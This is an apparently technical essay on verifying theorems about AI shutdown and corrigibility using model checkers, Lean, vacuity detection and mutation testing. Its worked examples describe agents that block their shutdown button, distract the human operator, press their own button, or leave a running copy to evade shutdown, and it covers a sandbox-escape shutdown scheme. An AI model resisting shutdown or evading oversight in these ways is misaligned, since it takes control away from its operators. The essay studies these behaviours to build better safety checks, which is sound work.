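Ties for the best action are rare in a model with arbitrary rewards, but utility indifference makes them normal, because it removes any gain from causing or preventing a press. If pressing and blocking the button also lose no reward, a successful design leaves the agent with several optimal actions, some of which its operators would hate. Holtman's mathematical definition doesn't specify which one the agent picks, but his simulator lists them all. In one run, in a toy model of a car factory where pressing or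 disabling the button did not reduce production, the simulator printed three traces. The agent left the button alone in the first, pressed it in the second and disabled it in the third. If the simulator had printed only the first, the design would have looked safe.

The wording of a theorem matters for the same reason. In the button model at q = 0.1, at least one optimal policy leaves the button alone, but not all of them do. An operator would be reassured only by a theorem that covers every optimal policy. Nayebi's condition for resisting shutdown requires a strict inequality, so it does not determine what an agent does when shutting down and continuing are worth exactly the same.

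Ties become more complicated when an agent can change its own reward function or build a successor. The successor may be indifferent between two actions that the original agent values very differently. Holtman's simulator assumes the worst case, so the original agent expects the successor to choose the tied action that the original agent values least.

Rounding can create or destroy a tie. Computers usually store decimal fractions approximately, and in most programming languages 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3. In the first version of Holtman's simulator, rounding errors produced a few traces in which the button press came one step late. A program can treat values as equal if they differ by less than some small amount, but it may then report a tie where the agent has a slight preference. Exact fractions, which many languages support, are better for a small model.

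The simplest strategies that PRISM exports give a single action for each state, so a user who exports one at q = 0.1 sees either working or blocking and cannot tell that the two are tied. PRISM can also repeat a calculation over a range of values for any constant in the model. To find the tie, the user can make the agent's first action a constant, calculate the best total reward for each of the three actions, and check which totals are equal.

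### Choosing a tool

The main difference between the available tools is how much of the agent's reasoning the author has to write.

| Tool | Who works out the optimal action | How the human can act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | The author's program | However the author likes |
| TLA+ or Quint | The author, in the specification | Presses or doesn't, without a built-in probability |
| Alloy | The author, in the specification | Presses or doesn't, without a built-in probability |
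| PRISM | The tool | With a given probability |
| PRISM-games | The tool | With a given probability, or as a player with a goal |
| Lean | The author, in definitions that run | However the author can define it |

For a model this small, ordinary code is probably the best starting point. It can list ties, use exact fractions and follow unusual decision rules, such as evaluating options as if nobody will press the button. It can also be fast; all the simulations in Holtman's paper ran in under two seconds on one processor core. But the programmer's own tests are the only protection against bugs, and Holtman found that devising such tests was the main difficulty in building the simulator. Writing the model again in PRISM gives an independent check on the values.

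TLA+ is most useful when the order of events is the hard part, for instance when several operators can send shutdown commands over an unreliable network. TLC, the checker Amazon used, visits every reachable state, so it needs finite sets of values. According to the comments in *Reals*, a standard TLA+ module, TLC does not handle real numbers and reports an error if a specification requires it to. The button model can avoid this by counting probability in tenths. If q is k tenths, working is worth 12 − k, which is a whole number. Harder cases could use a module of rational numbers, as Andrew Helwer suggested in *Numerical correctness vs logical correctness* (2021), a discussion on the TLA+ mailing list.

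TLC can also check Quint specifications once they are translated into TLA+, and so can another checker called Apalache. Apalache turns the model into a set of constraints and uses a solver to look for values that satisfy them, so it can handle ranges of numbers far too large for TLC to list. But it checks runs only up to a fixed number of steps, ten by default, so a shutdown model in which the agent waits eleven steps before blocking its button would pass a default check. Apalache also handles only some liveness properties. *The current state of TLA⁺ development* (2025) lists TLC as the only TLA+ checker that handles liveness fully.

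The TLA+ tools rarely get a new version number. The TLA⁺ Foundation posts every change to a pre-release numbered 1.8.0, and TLA+'s *Releases* also lists an older 1.7 series. Quint had reached version 0.32.0 by August 2026. cljdoc's *What Quint actually emits* (2026), written that month by the maintainers of a library that reads Quint's output, reports that Quint exits without an error when asked to run a test whose name matches nothing, so a misspelt test name looks like a pass. When Quint verifies a property, a misspelt name and a real counterexample produce the same exit code, so an automated check needs to look for the trace itself to tell them apart.

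Alloy is better suited to questions about which structures can exist, like Zave's rings or an ordering of preferences that meets a list of conditions. It handles arithmetic poorly. Its integers run from −8 to 7 by default, so the value of blocking the button, 11, does not fit unless the user widens the range. Alloy 6, released in 2021, added variables that change over time, so users can now describe the two periods directly.

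PRISM is the closest fit to the button model. One line of its language describes what happens when the agent works in period 1:

```
[work] t=1 -> q:(t'=2)&(on'=false) + (1-q):(t'=2);
```

This means that the period t becomes 2 either way, and with probability q the agent is no longer on. PRISM 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, added discounted rewards for MDPs and several fixes to how it generates optimal strategies. Larger models bring some risk of numerical error. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tools in competitions rely on variants of value iteration, which repeats a calculation like the equation for V(s) until the values settle. The result may be slightly inaccurate, which is enough to hide a tie.

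PRISM also repairs some modelling mistakes automatically. If it reaches a state with no way out, it adds a step from that state back to itself and prints a warning. Suppose the button model attaches the reward of 10 to the state of running in period 2 but doesn't specify what comes next. The added step would then give the agent another reward of 10 each time it repeats, making the total reward infinite. An explicit final state with no reward prevents this.

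An author needs PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, only if the human has a goal too. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes how it handles games with chance events in which players take turns or move at the same time. Every variable must have finitely many values. The user can export the resulting strategies, simulate them or check them further. PRISM-games has had fewer recent releases than PRISM, and its download page lists version 3.2.1, from January 2024, as current. Adding a second player also requires an assumption about how well the human plays, because the agent's best action depends on it.

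Lean is worth the extra work when the theorem is already in Lean, because the proof and the program can then share definitions. An author can define the value of each action using exact fractions, run the definition at q = 1/2 to get 7, 11 and 1, and then prove that blocking is the only optimal action for every q from just above 1/10 up to 1, which no number of runs could establish. But Lean can also define things it cannot run. Its main mathematical library has no general procedure for computing whether two real numbers are equal, so a program cannot use real numbers to look for ties. If the theorem is about real numbers and the program uses fractions, the author still has to show that the two agree.

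## First check: can the assumptions hold, and is the button ever pressed

A theorem about shutdown is vacuous if no agent can meet its assumptions, or if nobody ever presses the button of an agent that does. Both problems are worth ruling out first, because they are easy to detect and either one makes further checking pointless. Hardware engineers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s, in which a property passes only because the condition that triggers it never occurs, and many of their tools now check for this automatically.

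### How a model checker detects a vacuous pass

Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant described the problem in a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor and called it antecedent failure. The antecedent is the "if" part of a conditional. Engineers write the property "every request is eventually followed by a ready signal" as G(req → F ready), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". This property holds in any model without requests, even if the system has no ready signal.

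Searching the model for a button press catches requirements that pass only because the button is never pressed, but some vacuous passes are harder to see. Suppose a designer requires that after a press the agent is off at the next step or has asked for confirmation. An agent that answers every press by asking for confirmation satisfies this and never has to shut down. The button is pressed, so the requirement does apply, but the agent would still pass if the words "is off at the next step" were removed.

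In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, gave a definition that covers both cases. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, state it in terms of subformulas, the parts that make up a property. A subformula does not affect the result if the model still satisfies the property however that subformula is changed. A property passes vacuously if it has a subformula that does not affect the result.

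"Any change whatever" sounds like an endless series of checks, but for a subformula that occurs once, a single check is enough. If it stands under an even number of negations, making it false makes the property hardest to satisfy. If it stands under an odd number, making it true does. A model that passes with the hardest replacement also passes with every other one. Since "A → B" is short for "not A, or B", A stands under one negation and B under none. The request property therefore needs two tests:

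- Replace "ready" with false. The property becomes G(¬req), meaning that no request ever occurs.
- Replace "req" with true. The property becomes GF ready, meaning that the ready signal keeps recurring, with or without requests.

If the model satisfies either of these, its original pass was vacuous.

The IBM group applied the test only to certain subformulas because they thought the others would not give interesting results. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended it to every subformula and to a richer logic. Their version catches the agent that always asks for confirmation, because the property still holds when "is off at the next step" is replaced with false.

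A failed test is also useful, because the model checker returns a counterexample. A counterexample to "no request ever occurs" is a run with a request in it, and since the model satisfies the original property, a ready signal must follow the request. The IBM group called such a run an interesting witness, and the altered property that produces it is a witness formula. For a shutdown theorem, the witness is a run in which somebody presses the button and the agent stops, and an author who has never seen such a run has little reason to trust the theorem.

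Each replacement needs another run of the model checker. For this reason, Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, describe vacuity detection as effective but relatively demanding in computation. An author can save some runs by testing only the smallest subformulas, because a larger one is irrelevant only if everything inside it is irrelevant too. The button model is so small that the extra computation doesn't matter.

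The replacement test can fail when the same subformula occurs twice. Consider the property that an agent that is off stays off, or G(off → X off), where X means "at the next step". Replacing both occurrences of "off" with true, or both with false, gives a formula that holds in every model, so the test is uninformative. One could try every replacement that the model can express, but Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, point out that the test's result for a property like this can then change when someone adds an unrelated variable to the model. They propose a definition of vacuity that avoids this problem. Checking it can take a lot of computation in general, but for properties that must hold on every run, as most shutdown properties must, it is no harder than ordinary model checking. In a small model it is simpler to replace one occurrence at a time.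 That gives "the agent is never off" and "the agent is off at every step after the first", which are both worth testing.

### IBM's 20% and the false alarms

The IBM group reported that when engineers began to verify a new hardware design, about a fifth (20%) of its specifications typically passed vacuously at first. In the group's experience such a pass was always a sign of a genuine fault, meaning a mistake in the design, its specification or its environment (the part of the model that supplies the inputs). The 20% is therefore not the share of designs that were faulty. It summarizes one laboratory's experience with hardware, and nobody seems to have produced a comparable figure for theorems about agents.

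Later researchers found that users often did not care about vacuity reports. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, discuss a traffic light that must eventually turn green whenever a car approaches. Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. For such a light, the property still holds when "a car approaches" is replaced with "true", so the test reports a vacuous pass even though the light works. The property is arguably too weak for this light, but engineers often apply a standard set of properties to many systems. Ben-David and Kupferman warn that too many such reports lead designers to ignore vacuity altogether. Some tools report only particular cases so that users don't lose patience.

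The "always" in IBM's report may still have been accurate, because the IBM group left out the subformulas they considered uninteresting, and a test of every subformula will produce more reports that nobody needs. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, one of whom had been in the IBM group, returned to the question years later in *Vacuity in practice* (2015). They accept that users do not consider every vacuity a problem, and restrict the test to what they call temporal antecedent failure, in which the condition may be a sequence of events. For example, a property may apply only after an operator has pressed the button and then confirmed the press, in a model where nobody ever confirms. In their experience this type always indicated a problem, and checking for it added a negligible amount to the running time.

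Ben-David and Kupferman prefer to rank the reports. They calculate the probability that the altered property holds on a random run, where a coin toss decides whether each basic fact is true at each step. The lower the probability, the more alarming the report. "No request ever occurs" has probability 0 and ranks at the top, while "the ready signal keeps recurring" has probability 1 and ranks at the bottom.

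This ranking is less suitable for shutdown. Suppose the property is that the agent is eventually off after every press. Replacing the press with true gives "the agent is off again and again, pressed or not", which also has probability 1, so the report would rank at the bottom. Yet an agent that presses its own button at the start and stays off would trigger this report, and the third of the five desiderata is meant to exclude that agent. An author with only two or three reports can read them all.

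Vacuity detection is now part of most industrial model-checking tools, according to *timed vacuity*, which extends the idea to properties with deadlines. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) names JasperGold, a commercial tool for checking chip designs, as one that reports vacuous properties, and lists three causes: conditions that never become active, environments with too many constraints, and mismatched signal names. Any of these could occur in a model of an agent. In the button model, setting q to 0 constrains the human too much. If the property refers to a variable called "pressed" but the model sets one called "press", the check may pass every agent.

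### The agent that blocks its button

In the three-action button model, the agent that blocks its button satisfies "if the agent receives a press, it is off at the next step" only because it never receives a press. The replacement test detects this by replacing "it is off at the next step" with "false". The property then becomes "the agent never receives a press", which the blocking agent also satisfies. At q = 0.5, an agent that works fails this altered property. The counterexample, a run in which the human presses the button and the agent stops, is the witness an author wants to see.

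The other replacement sets "the agent receives a press" to true, which leaves "the agent is off at the next step, whatever happens". The agent that presses its own button satisfies this, so its pass is vacuous too. Together, the two replacements expose both blocking and self-pressing, though the original property mentioned neither.

The second report can be a false alarm. At q = 1 the human always presses the button, so an agent that works is always off at the next step and triggers the report, even though nothing is wrong with the agent. The report still shows that the model has no run at q = 1 where the agent works and the human leaves it alone.

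The result depends on which runs the checker examines. If the model allows all three actions, some run contains a press, so "the agent never receives a press" fails and the checker reports nothing unusual. The vacuity appears only after the author removes the non-optimal actions, and ties can hide it again. At q = 0.1, working and blocking are both optimal, so a check of all optimal runs together finds a press in the working agent's runs. Checking each optimal policy separately shows that the blocking agent passes vacuously.

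The blocking agent no longer passes if the model lets the human try to press a blocked button and the property becomes "if the human tries to press the button, the agent is off at the next step". If the human tries with probability q whatever the agent does, the two wordings give these results for the optimal agent:

| q | Optimal action | "If the agent receives a press" | "If the human tries to press" |
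|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Work | Holds vacuously | Holds vacuously |
| 0.05 | Work | Holds | Holds |
| 0.1 | Work or block | Holds, but vacuously for the agent that blocks | Fails for the agent that blocks |
| 0.5 | Block | Holds vacuously | Fails |
| 1 | Block | Holds vacuously | Fails |

With the first wording, an author who checked only whether the property holds would see a pass in every row. With the second, the checker returns a trace at q = 0.5 in which the agent blocks the button, the human tries to press it, and the agent keeps running.

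The second wording has a similar weakness. If the agent has a fourth action, distracting the human, which also earns a reward of 1 and ensures that the human never tries to press, then an agent that takes it passes, again vacuously. The author could move the condition back another step, to "if the human wants to press", but an agent might influence what the human wants. Only a condition that the agent cannot affect avoids this problem. The author can create one by having the human decide before the agent acts, but that leaves manipulation out of the model. It is probably better to keep the distraction in the model, run the vacuity test, and treat "the human never tries to press" as a finding about the agent.

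When an author samples runs instead of examining them all, the sample may contain no press by chance. Ball and Kupferman distinguish strong vacuity, where the system itself makes part of the specification irrelevant, from weak vacuity, where that part played no role in the tests that were run. Weak vacuity may mean only that more tests are needed. At q = 0.05, the optimal agent works and stops when the human presses, but 20 sampled runs have a 36% chance of containing no press. With 100 runs, the chance falls to about 0.6%. At q = 0.5, the blocking agent never receives a press, however many runs the author samples.

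### Whether the assumptions can all hold

The replacements test the conditions inside a property but not the assumptions of a theorem, which determine the agents and worlds it applies to. To test the assumptions, an author needs a different kind of witness, a concrete agent in a concrete world that meets all of them. In a small enough model, a program can search for one by trying every combination.

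A draft theorem in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suits this check because its assumptions are explicit. The paper considers an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with worrying abilities can escape it and reach a shutdown button just outside. An AI too weak to reach the button does its work, while a stronger one presses it and shuts down.

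The theorem describes each AI by a vector of its capabilities. Its main assumption is that for every dangerous vector c there is a "(componentwise) strictly lower" vector a that meets four conditions:

- (a) An AI with capabilities a, or any above a, can break out of the inner box.
- (b) At some point people will try an AI with capabilities b, where a < b < c, and finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones.
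- (c) That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- (d) People will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

It follows that nobody ever creates an AI with a dangerous vector. Before anyone could build c, they would have tried b, seen it shut itself down, and stopped. The argument is valid, so the remaining question is which worlds satisfy the assumption.

Suppose there are two capabilities, hacking and persuasion, each at level 0, 1 or 2. That makes nine vectors and 512 possible sets of dangerous vectors. If the set is empty, the assumption holds trivially because it only concerns dangerous vectors, and the conclusion is trivial too. If (0, 0) is dangerous, the assumption fails because no vector is lower.

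The other cases depend on what "strictly lower" means. If a must be lower than b in both capabilities, and b lower than c in both, then c needs two levels below it in each, which only (2, 2) has. The assumption can then hold for only two of the 512 sets, the empty set and the set containing only (2, 2). In the second case, a has to be (0, 0), so even the weakest AI must be able to leave the inner box, and presumably every stronger AI can too. The theorem is not vacuous in this case, but the inner box can't contain any AI, and every AI can reach the button instead of doing its work.

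A looser reading requires the lower vector to be lower in at least one capability and higher in none. The assumption can then hold for 64 of the 512 sets. At least one vector is dangerous in 63 of these, and in seven of those the weakest AI can stay inside the inner box and work. In all seven, the dangerous vectors are among (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The looser reading is the better choice because Conitzer's proof works on either.

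Part of the difficulty comes from the coarse grid, since a finer scale would leave more room between a, b and c. The proof would also work if a and b were the same vector, which would help on any grid. But if an expert hacker with no powers of persuasion is dangerous, the assumption fails on the strict reading however fine the scale is, because no vector is lower than that AI's (2, 0) in both capabilities.

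Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and offers the theorem to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof, not to reassure. For example, condition (b) rules out sudden jumps in capability, and (d) rules out people who carry on regardless. On the strict reading, the grid does contain a witness with a dangerous vector, but its inner box is useless, which is easy to miss on paper. An author who only asked the program whether such a witness exists would get the answer "yes" and would have to look at the witness to notice the problem.

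### Vacuous theorems in Lean

A program can look for a contradiction among the assumptions of a Lean theorem, even though it cannot try every agent and world the theorem covers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) built checkers to audit collections of mathematical problems used to test AI provers. Their vacuity checker uses Lean's automatic methods to try to prove that a theorem's assumptions cannot all be true. If a theorem assumes both x < 0 and x > 0, for example, these methods succeed at once. Another checker searches small ranges of values for a counterexample, and a third flags statements declared as axioms instead of proved.

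They ran the checkers on five benchmarks in 13 released versions, which contain 10,318 problems if one counts the repeats:

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full version | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
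| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The 13 versions had 4,833 findings in total. Most are warnings that may be harmless, such as a division where the checker could not prove that the divisor is nonzero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, which would hide the gap in utility indifference. Only 398 findings came with a proof that the statement was defective. Of these, 199 were axioms, all in ProverBench, and 79 were counterexamples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give no separate count of vacuous theorems. Their totals are not error rates, because the versions overlap.

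One vacuous theorem in an earlier version of CombiBench concerns an endless string of the letters a and b that repeats with smallest period N. The Lean version expressed "smallest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and shifting a string by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period of every string under the Lean definition, and no string can meet the assumption. An AI model used this contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines, without any of the intended mathematics. Testing the assumptions on a single string, such as "aab" repeated forever, would have revealed the mistake.

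*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and rechecks the existing proof in Lean. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions from optics, prompted this test. The Lean statement had looked faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a review of the proof found that two of the assumptions could not both hold.

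Neither test can show that the assumptions are consistent. Lean's automatic methods may miss a contradiction that is hard to find, and the placeholder test works only if the proof uses the contradiction. In the earlier example of a shutdown theorem with three incompatible assumptions, a proof that the agent halts after a press could cite the assumption that it does. That proof would fail with a placeholder as the conclusion, so the test would miss the contradiction.

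A theorem can also be vacuous because of its definitions. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems translated into Lean, lists eleven suspicious patterns, most of which Lean accepts. In one, the theorem's central concept is defined as "True". If someone defined "corrigible" this way, every agent would be corrigible, and the theorem would look normal to anyone who did not look up the definition.

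The most reliable remedy is to construct an example in Lean and prove that it meets the assumptions. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with proofs in Lean, identifies vacuity as the most important failure that a successful check cannot rule out. Its definitions might describe no geometric object. Constructing certain known examples, called Wolf spaces, in Lean would settle this, but nobody has done so yet. The paper's theorems also rely on results from earlier papers, and if one of those results is false as stated in Lean, the theorems hold vacuously. During the project, AI agents found false claims in two of the sources.

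Constructing an example is usually much easier for a theorem about agents than for one in geometry. The author can take the button model at q = 0.05, define the agent that works, and prove that it meets each assumption and stops in the run where the human presses. If no example seems to work, the assumptions may be impossible to satisfy together, as happens with some lists of conditions on an agent's preferences. Proving that would itself be a result.

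## Second check: does the property reject agents known to be unsafe

A theorem can pass the first check and still prove a property that unsafe agents also have. An author can test for this by describing a few plainly unsafe agents and checking whether the property rejects each one. This is a form of mutation testing, in which software testers make a small deliberate change to a program and rerun its tests on the changed version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, and the tests have a gap unless the change didn't affect the program's behavior.

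### Planting faults in programs and in specifications

The same idea works when a formal specification takes the place of the tests. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applies it to Dafny, a language whose programs include specifications that a verifier checks. The tool inserts faults of 40 kinds into a program, and the verifier checks each faulty version, or mutant. If a mutant passes, the specification may be too weak. Amaral ran the tool on 794 programs, examined some of the surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code.

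*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the specification and keeps the program fixed. If the program also satisfies a stricter version of its specification, the original permits some behaviour that the program never shows, and someone has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. The tool makes one change at a time, such as replacing ≤ with <. It discards versions that have become vacuous, and versions that are weaker than or equivalent to the original, because the program is bound to satisfy those. It then reruns the full proof with each remaining version.

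IronSpec also includes a sanity checker, which flags any specification that ignores a routine's input or leaves its output unconstrained, and a method for writing small proofs about particular values. For example, a tester might try to prove that a sorting specification rejects [42, 500] as the sorted form of [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts that output. If this second proof succeeds, the specification is wrong.

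Goldweber and colleagues used these methods to find ten errors in the specifications of six verified systems. They got the first hint of five errors from the sanity checker, of three from the small proofs and of two from mutation. One specification, for an Amazon encryption library, would have allowed a routine that returns a single zero byte whatever the input. The library's existing code appeared to be correct, but the proof would not have prevented someone from replacing it with this useless routine. Another specification would have allowed a file server to answer certain requests with an error every time.

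The three errors that the small proofs exposed were in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets a network agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some members are dishonest. The specification wrongly prevented a dishonest member from forwarding certain signatures it had received, and wrongly allowed it to forge the signatures of honest members. The third error left a related function underspecified. The errors roughly offset each other, so the safety proof succeeded. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first, the proof failed, and they constructed a run that violated the safety property.

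Mutation had already hinted at this, because some of the surviving changes implied that the proof would still pass if the network had no dishonest members. Goldweber and colleagues counted these among their 13 false alarms, out of 61 surviving changes across all the specifications they tested, because restricting an adversary never endangers the protocol. But the same changes led to the closer look that found the errors, so the false-alarm count probably understates how useful the surviving changes were.

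### Four unsafe agents and four properties

For a shutdown theorem, the natural mutants are agents. In the button model, let q be 0.5, and let the human try to press the button with that probability whatever the agent does. There are four unsafe agents to test:

- One blocks the button in period 1.
- One works and carries on working after a press.
- One presses its own button.
- One is idle from the start. It stays switched on and does nothing, but shuts down if the human presses.

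The second and fourth agents need small additions to the model, because so far it stops the agent automatically after a press and lacks an option to do nothing. A fifth agent, which works until the human presses and then stops, serves as a control.

The check also uses four properties. The first two, "off after a received press" and "off after an attempted press", are the wordings compared in the first check. The third is "never presses its own button". The fourth, "works if nobody presses", means that the agent does its work in period 2 if neither it nor the human has pressed the button.

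| Agent | Off after a received press | Off after an attempted press | Never presses its own button | Works if nobody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and stops when pressed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Blocks the button | Passes vacuously | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ignores the button | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Presses its own button | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes vacuously |
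| Idle from the start | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

No single property rejects all four unsafe agents. The most obvious one, that the agent is off after it receives a press, rejects only the agent that ignores the button. The other three properties together reject every unsafe agent and accept the control. Adding the first property to these three doesn't change the verdict, because every press the agent receives is also one the human attempted. It is still worth checking because it distinguishes an agent that ignores its button from one that blocks it.

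The results depend on q. At q = 0 the human never tries to press the button, so the agents that block or ignore it pass all four properties. At q = 1 every run contains a press, and the idle agent passes all four. An author should therefore run this check with q strictly between 0 and 1, even if the theorem allows both endpoints.

The IronSpec approach also works here, and it can reveal an unsafe agent that the author has not thought of. Suppose the author has only the control agent and the first property. Changing "a received press" to "an attempted press" makes the property stricter, and the control still passes. The two versions give different results for runs in which the human tries to press, no press arrives, and the agent keeps running, and an agent that blocks its button produces such runs.

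Other surviving changes are false alarms. The control also passes if the last property requires work in both periods, but this stricter version rejects an agent that spends period 1 checking that its button works, and the operators may well want to allow such checks. The stricter version also rejects the agent that blocks its button, but only because blocking takes a whole period in this model. In Holtman's car factory, an agent could disable its button without losing any production.

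So far the author has stipulated what each unsafe agent does. The author can also put the fault in the rewards and let the agent optimise, which tests the program that calculates the optimal action as well as the property. Suppose an agent that has stopped earns c units in period 2. At q = 0.5, working is then worth 7 + c/2, blocking 11 and pressing 1 + c. The optimal agent blocks the button at c = 0, works at c = 10 and presses the button itself at c = 13. If the program's output doesn't change between these settings, the program has a bug. Holtman also used the simulator to reproduce known failures.

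### An agent that leaves a copy running

An agent could work in period 1 and also start a copy of itself on another machine. If the human presses the button, the original stops and the copy keeps working. This agent satisfies all four properties.

The model's state leaves out copies, so the copying agent produces exactly the same traces as the control, and no property defined by the traces it allows can reject one and accept the other. If T(a) is the set of traces that agent a can produce and P is the set that a property allows, then a passes when T(a) ⊆ P, so two agents with the same T(a) always get the same result.

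The author therefore has to add a variable to the model that records whether a copy is running. None of the four properties mentions this variable, so the author must also redefine "off" to mean that neither the agent nor any copy is running. The copying agent then fails the first two properties. An agent whose copy stops when the human presses the button still passes, as it should, because the fourth of the five desiderata allows an agent to build successors that obey shutdown commands. The original four properties correspond roughly to the other desiderata, and an author who had overlooked the fourth desideratum could have discovered it by testing the copying agent.

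The agent can still pass under the new model by scheduling its copy to start in period 3, because the model ends after period 2.

### Specifications written by language models

Nobody seems to have measured how often theorems about agents rely on properties that are too weak. The closest large body of evidence comes from studies in which language models wrote specifications for ordinary programs and a verifier accepted them.

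*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 accepted specifications of Java methods, most written by language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these, 22.7% placed no condition on the method's result, and 5.6% came with code that the model had altered. For each method, the researchers took five correct pairs of input and output and changed each output into as many as five wrong ones. The verifier then had to prove that the specification accepted or rejected each pair. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate, but about nine in ten of its accepted specifications with a condition on the result were vacuous because they excluded every valid input.

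Misu and colleagues then gave these scores as feedback to three coding agents writing specifications: Claude Code, Codex and VeriAct, which the researchers had built for the purpose. On tests the agents had not seen, Codex's share of adequate specifications rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. VeriAct's rose from 57% to 63% and from 25% to 28%, which could be due to chance. On the harder benchmark, the verifier accepted 68% of VeriAct's specifications, down from 87%. Stronger specifications are harder to prove, so anyone who judged the agents by acceptance alone would have concluded that the feedback made VeriAct worse.

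Another 2026 study measured how well test cases detect planted errors. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined 7,081 accepted specifications for programs in the language Rust. Only 42.3% passed three further checks: one for vacuity, one on test cases and one against a reference specification. The rest are not all wrong, since many of the flags came only from failed attempts at a proof. The researchers then made 943 changes to good specifications, and the test cases caught 771 of them:

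| Planted change | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Allows too few inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Allows too many inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Allows too many outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Allows too few outputs | 72 | 0 |

The result in the last row occurred because each task's correct outputs came from running a single correct program, which also happened to satisfy the stricter specification. A shutdown property can be too strict in the same way, so an author should test it on several safe agents. For example, if the control is the only safe agent tested, the requirement to work in both periods looks harmless.

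A specification can also be wrong because its author looked at the program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write specifications, each from a written requirement and a C program that might not meet it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and should fail verification against a faithful specification. Only about a quarter of the attempts on these wrong programs produced a specification that the researchers' tests classified as faithful. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

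To see why some wrong programs passed, they ran each specification as a check on up to 40 test cases. They classified 74 of the specifications as too weak to expose the fault and 111 as "misled", meaning they described what the faulty program did. On correct programs, the verifier accepted 22.7% of specifications when the models saw only the code and 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. This suggests that an author should choose the unsafe agents and write the property before studying the design meant to satisfy it.

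### Tests, models and people as judges

These studies also give some evidence on whether tests find errors that a reader would miss. The clearest comparison with a model is in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which had six models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The study then turned the specifications into Rust code and ran them on the official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had used to try to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right. GPT-5.3 Codex got 58%, but would have scored 77% if the tests had contained only cases that a specification should accept.

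When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. The comparison favours the tests because they also determined which specifications counted as wrong, so the figures leave out any error that the model found and the tests missed. But each of the 49 gets at least one concrete case wrong, so the model was certainly mistaken to approve it.

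Running a specification also avoids a problem with proofs, which can fail because they are difficult even when the specification is correct. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, required a model to prove that each specification accepted the correct outputs, and tested each specification on wrong outputs from mutated programs. The best model's specifications passed on only 28% of 164 tasks. But even with specifications written by experts, the best model completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164 tasks (30%). The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs as well as the quality of the specifications.

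A verifier's acceptance means much more when it also checks test cases. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 Dafny programs with assertions about what each program should return in particular cases. The verifier checks these assertions without running the program or looking at its body, so they pass only if the specification implies them. The researchers found 106 of the 110 final specifications equivalent to ones written by experts. Of the other four, one restricted the output too much and three allowed inputs they should have excluded. Assertions that were supposed to fail exposed all four. In seven of 165 earlier failed attempts, the program itself had verified, and only the assertions showed that the specification was too weak.

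The evidence about human judges is less direct. IronSpec found ten errors in specifications that people had written and reviewed. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that tests on generated inputs flagged about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. Wang, Jiang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference specifications as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those 61 probably defective.

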